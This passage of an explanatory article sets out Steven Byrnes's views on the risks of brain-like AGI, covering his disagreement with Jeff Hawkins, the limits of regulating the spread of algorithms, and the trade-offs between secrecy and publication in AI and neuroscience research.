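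Jeff Hawkins, whose Thousand Brains Project publishes its code, takes nearly the opposite view. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that an artificial neocortex would not threaten humanity by itself. Byrnes expects someone to add a reward function to it. Byrnes has the better argument on this point, because a company that wants a working product can't leave out whatever makes the product act.

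Byrnes doesn't think governments could stop such research from spreading. The United States once restricted the export of an encryption algorithm, which spread anyway, and the courts later struck down the restrictions. Regulators can find a giant data centre, but they could not keep track of every group with ten graphics processors.

Byrnes thinks developers could slow down for safety testing only if one group were far ahead and kept its algorithm secret, and even then he expects them to gain months at best. Secrecy would prevent outsiders from assessing the risks or helping with alignment, but publishing the algorithm would allow thousands of groups to build the same system.

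Restrictions on language models might even make the problem worse. One commenter suggested that limits on computing power would push companies to look for more efficient algorithms. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has argued that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because language models drew attention away from other ideas. If so, a slowdown in language models could send researchers back to those ideas. Byrnes also worries that people developing alternatives will present their work as safer and win over campaigners who want to pause AI. A volunteer for PauseAI, one such campaign group, replied that the group opposes more capable AI of any kind.

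Byrnes publishes on drives but not on the learning algorithm, a compromise that is hard to apply to neuroscience as a whole. The 2026 mouse experiment that found tailored teaching signals at individual neurons was ordinary research into how brains learn, but its finding is also the kind of clue that someone trying to reconstruct the cortical algorithm would want.
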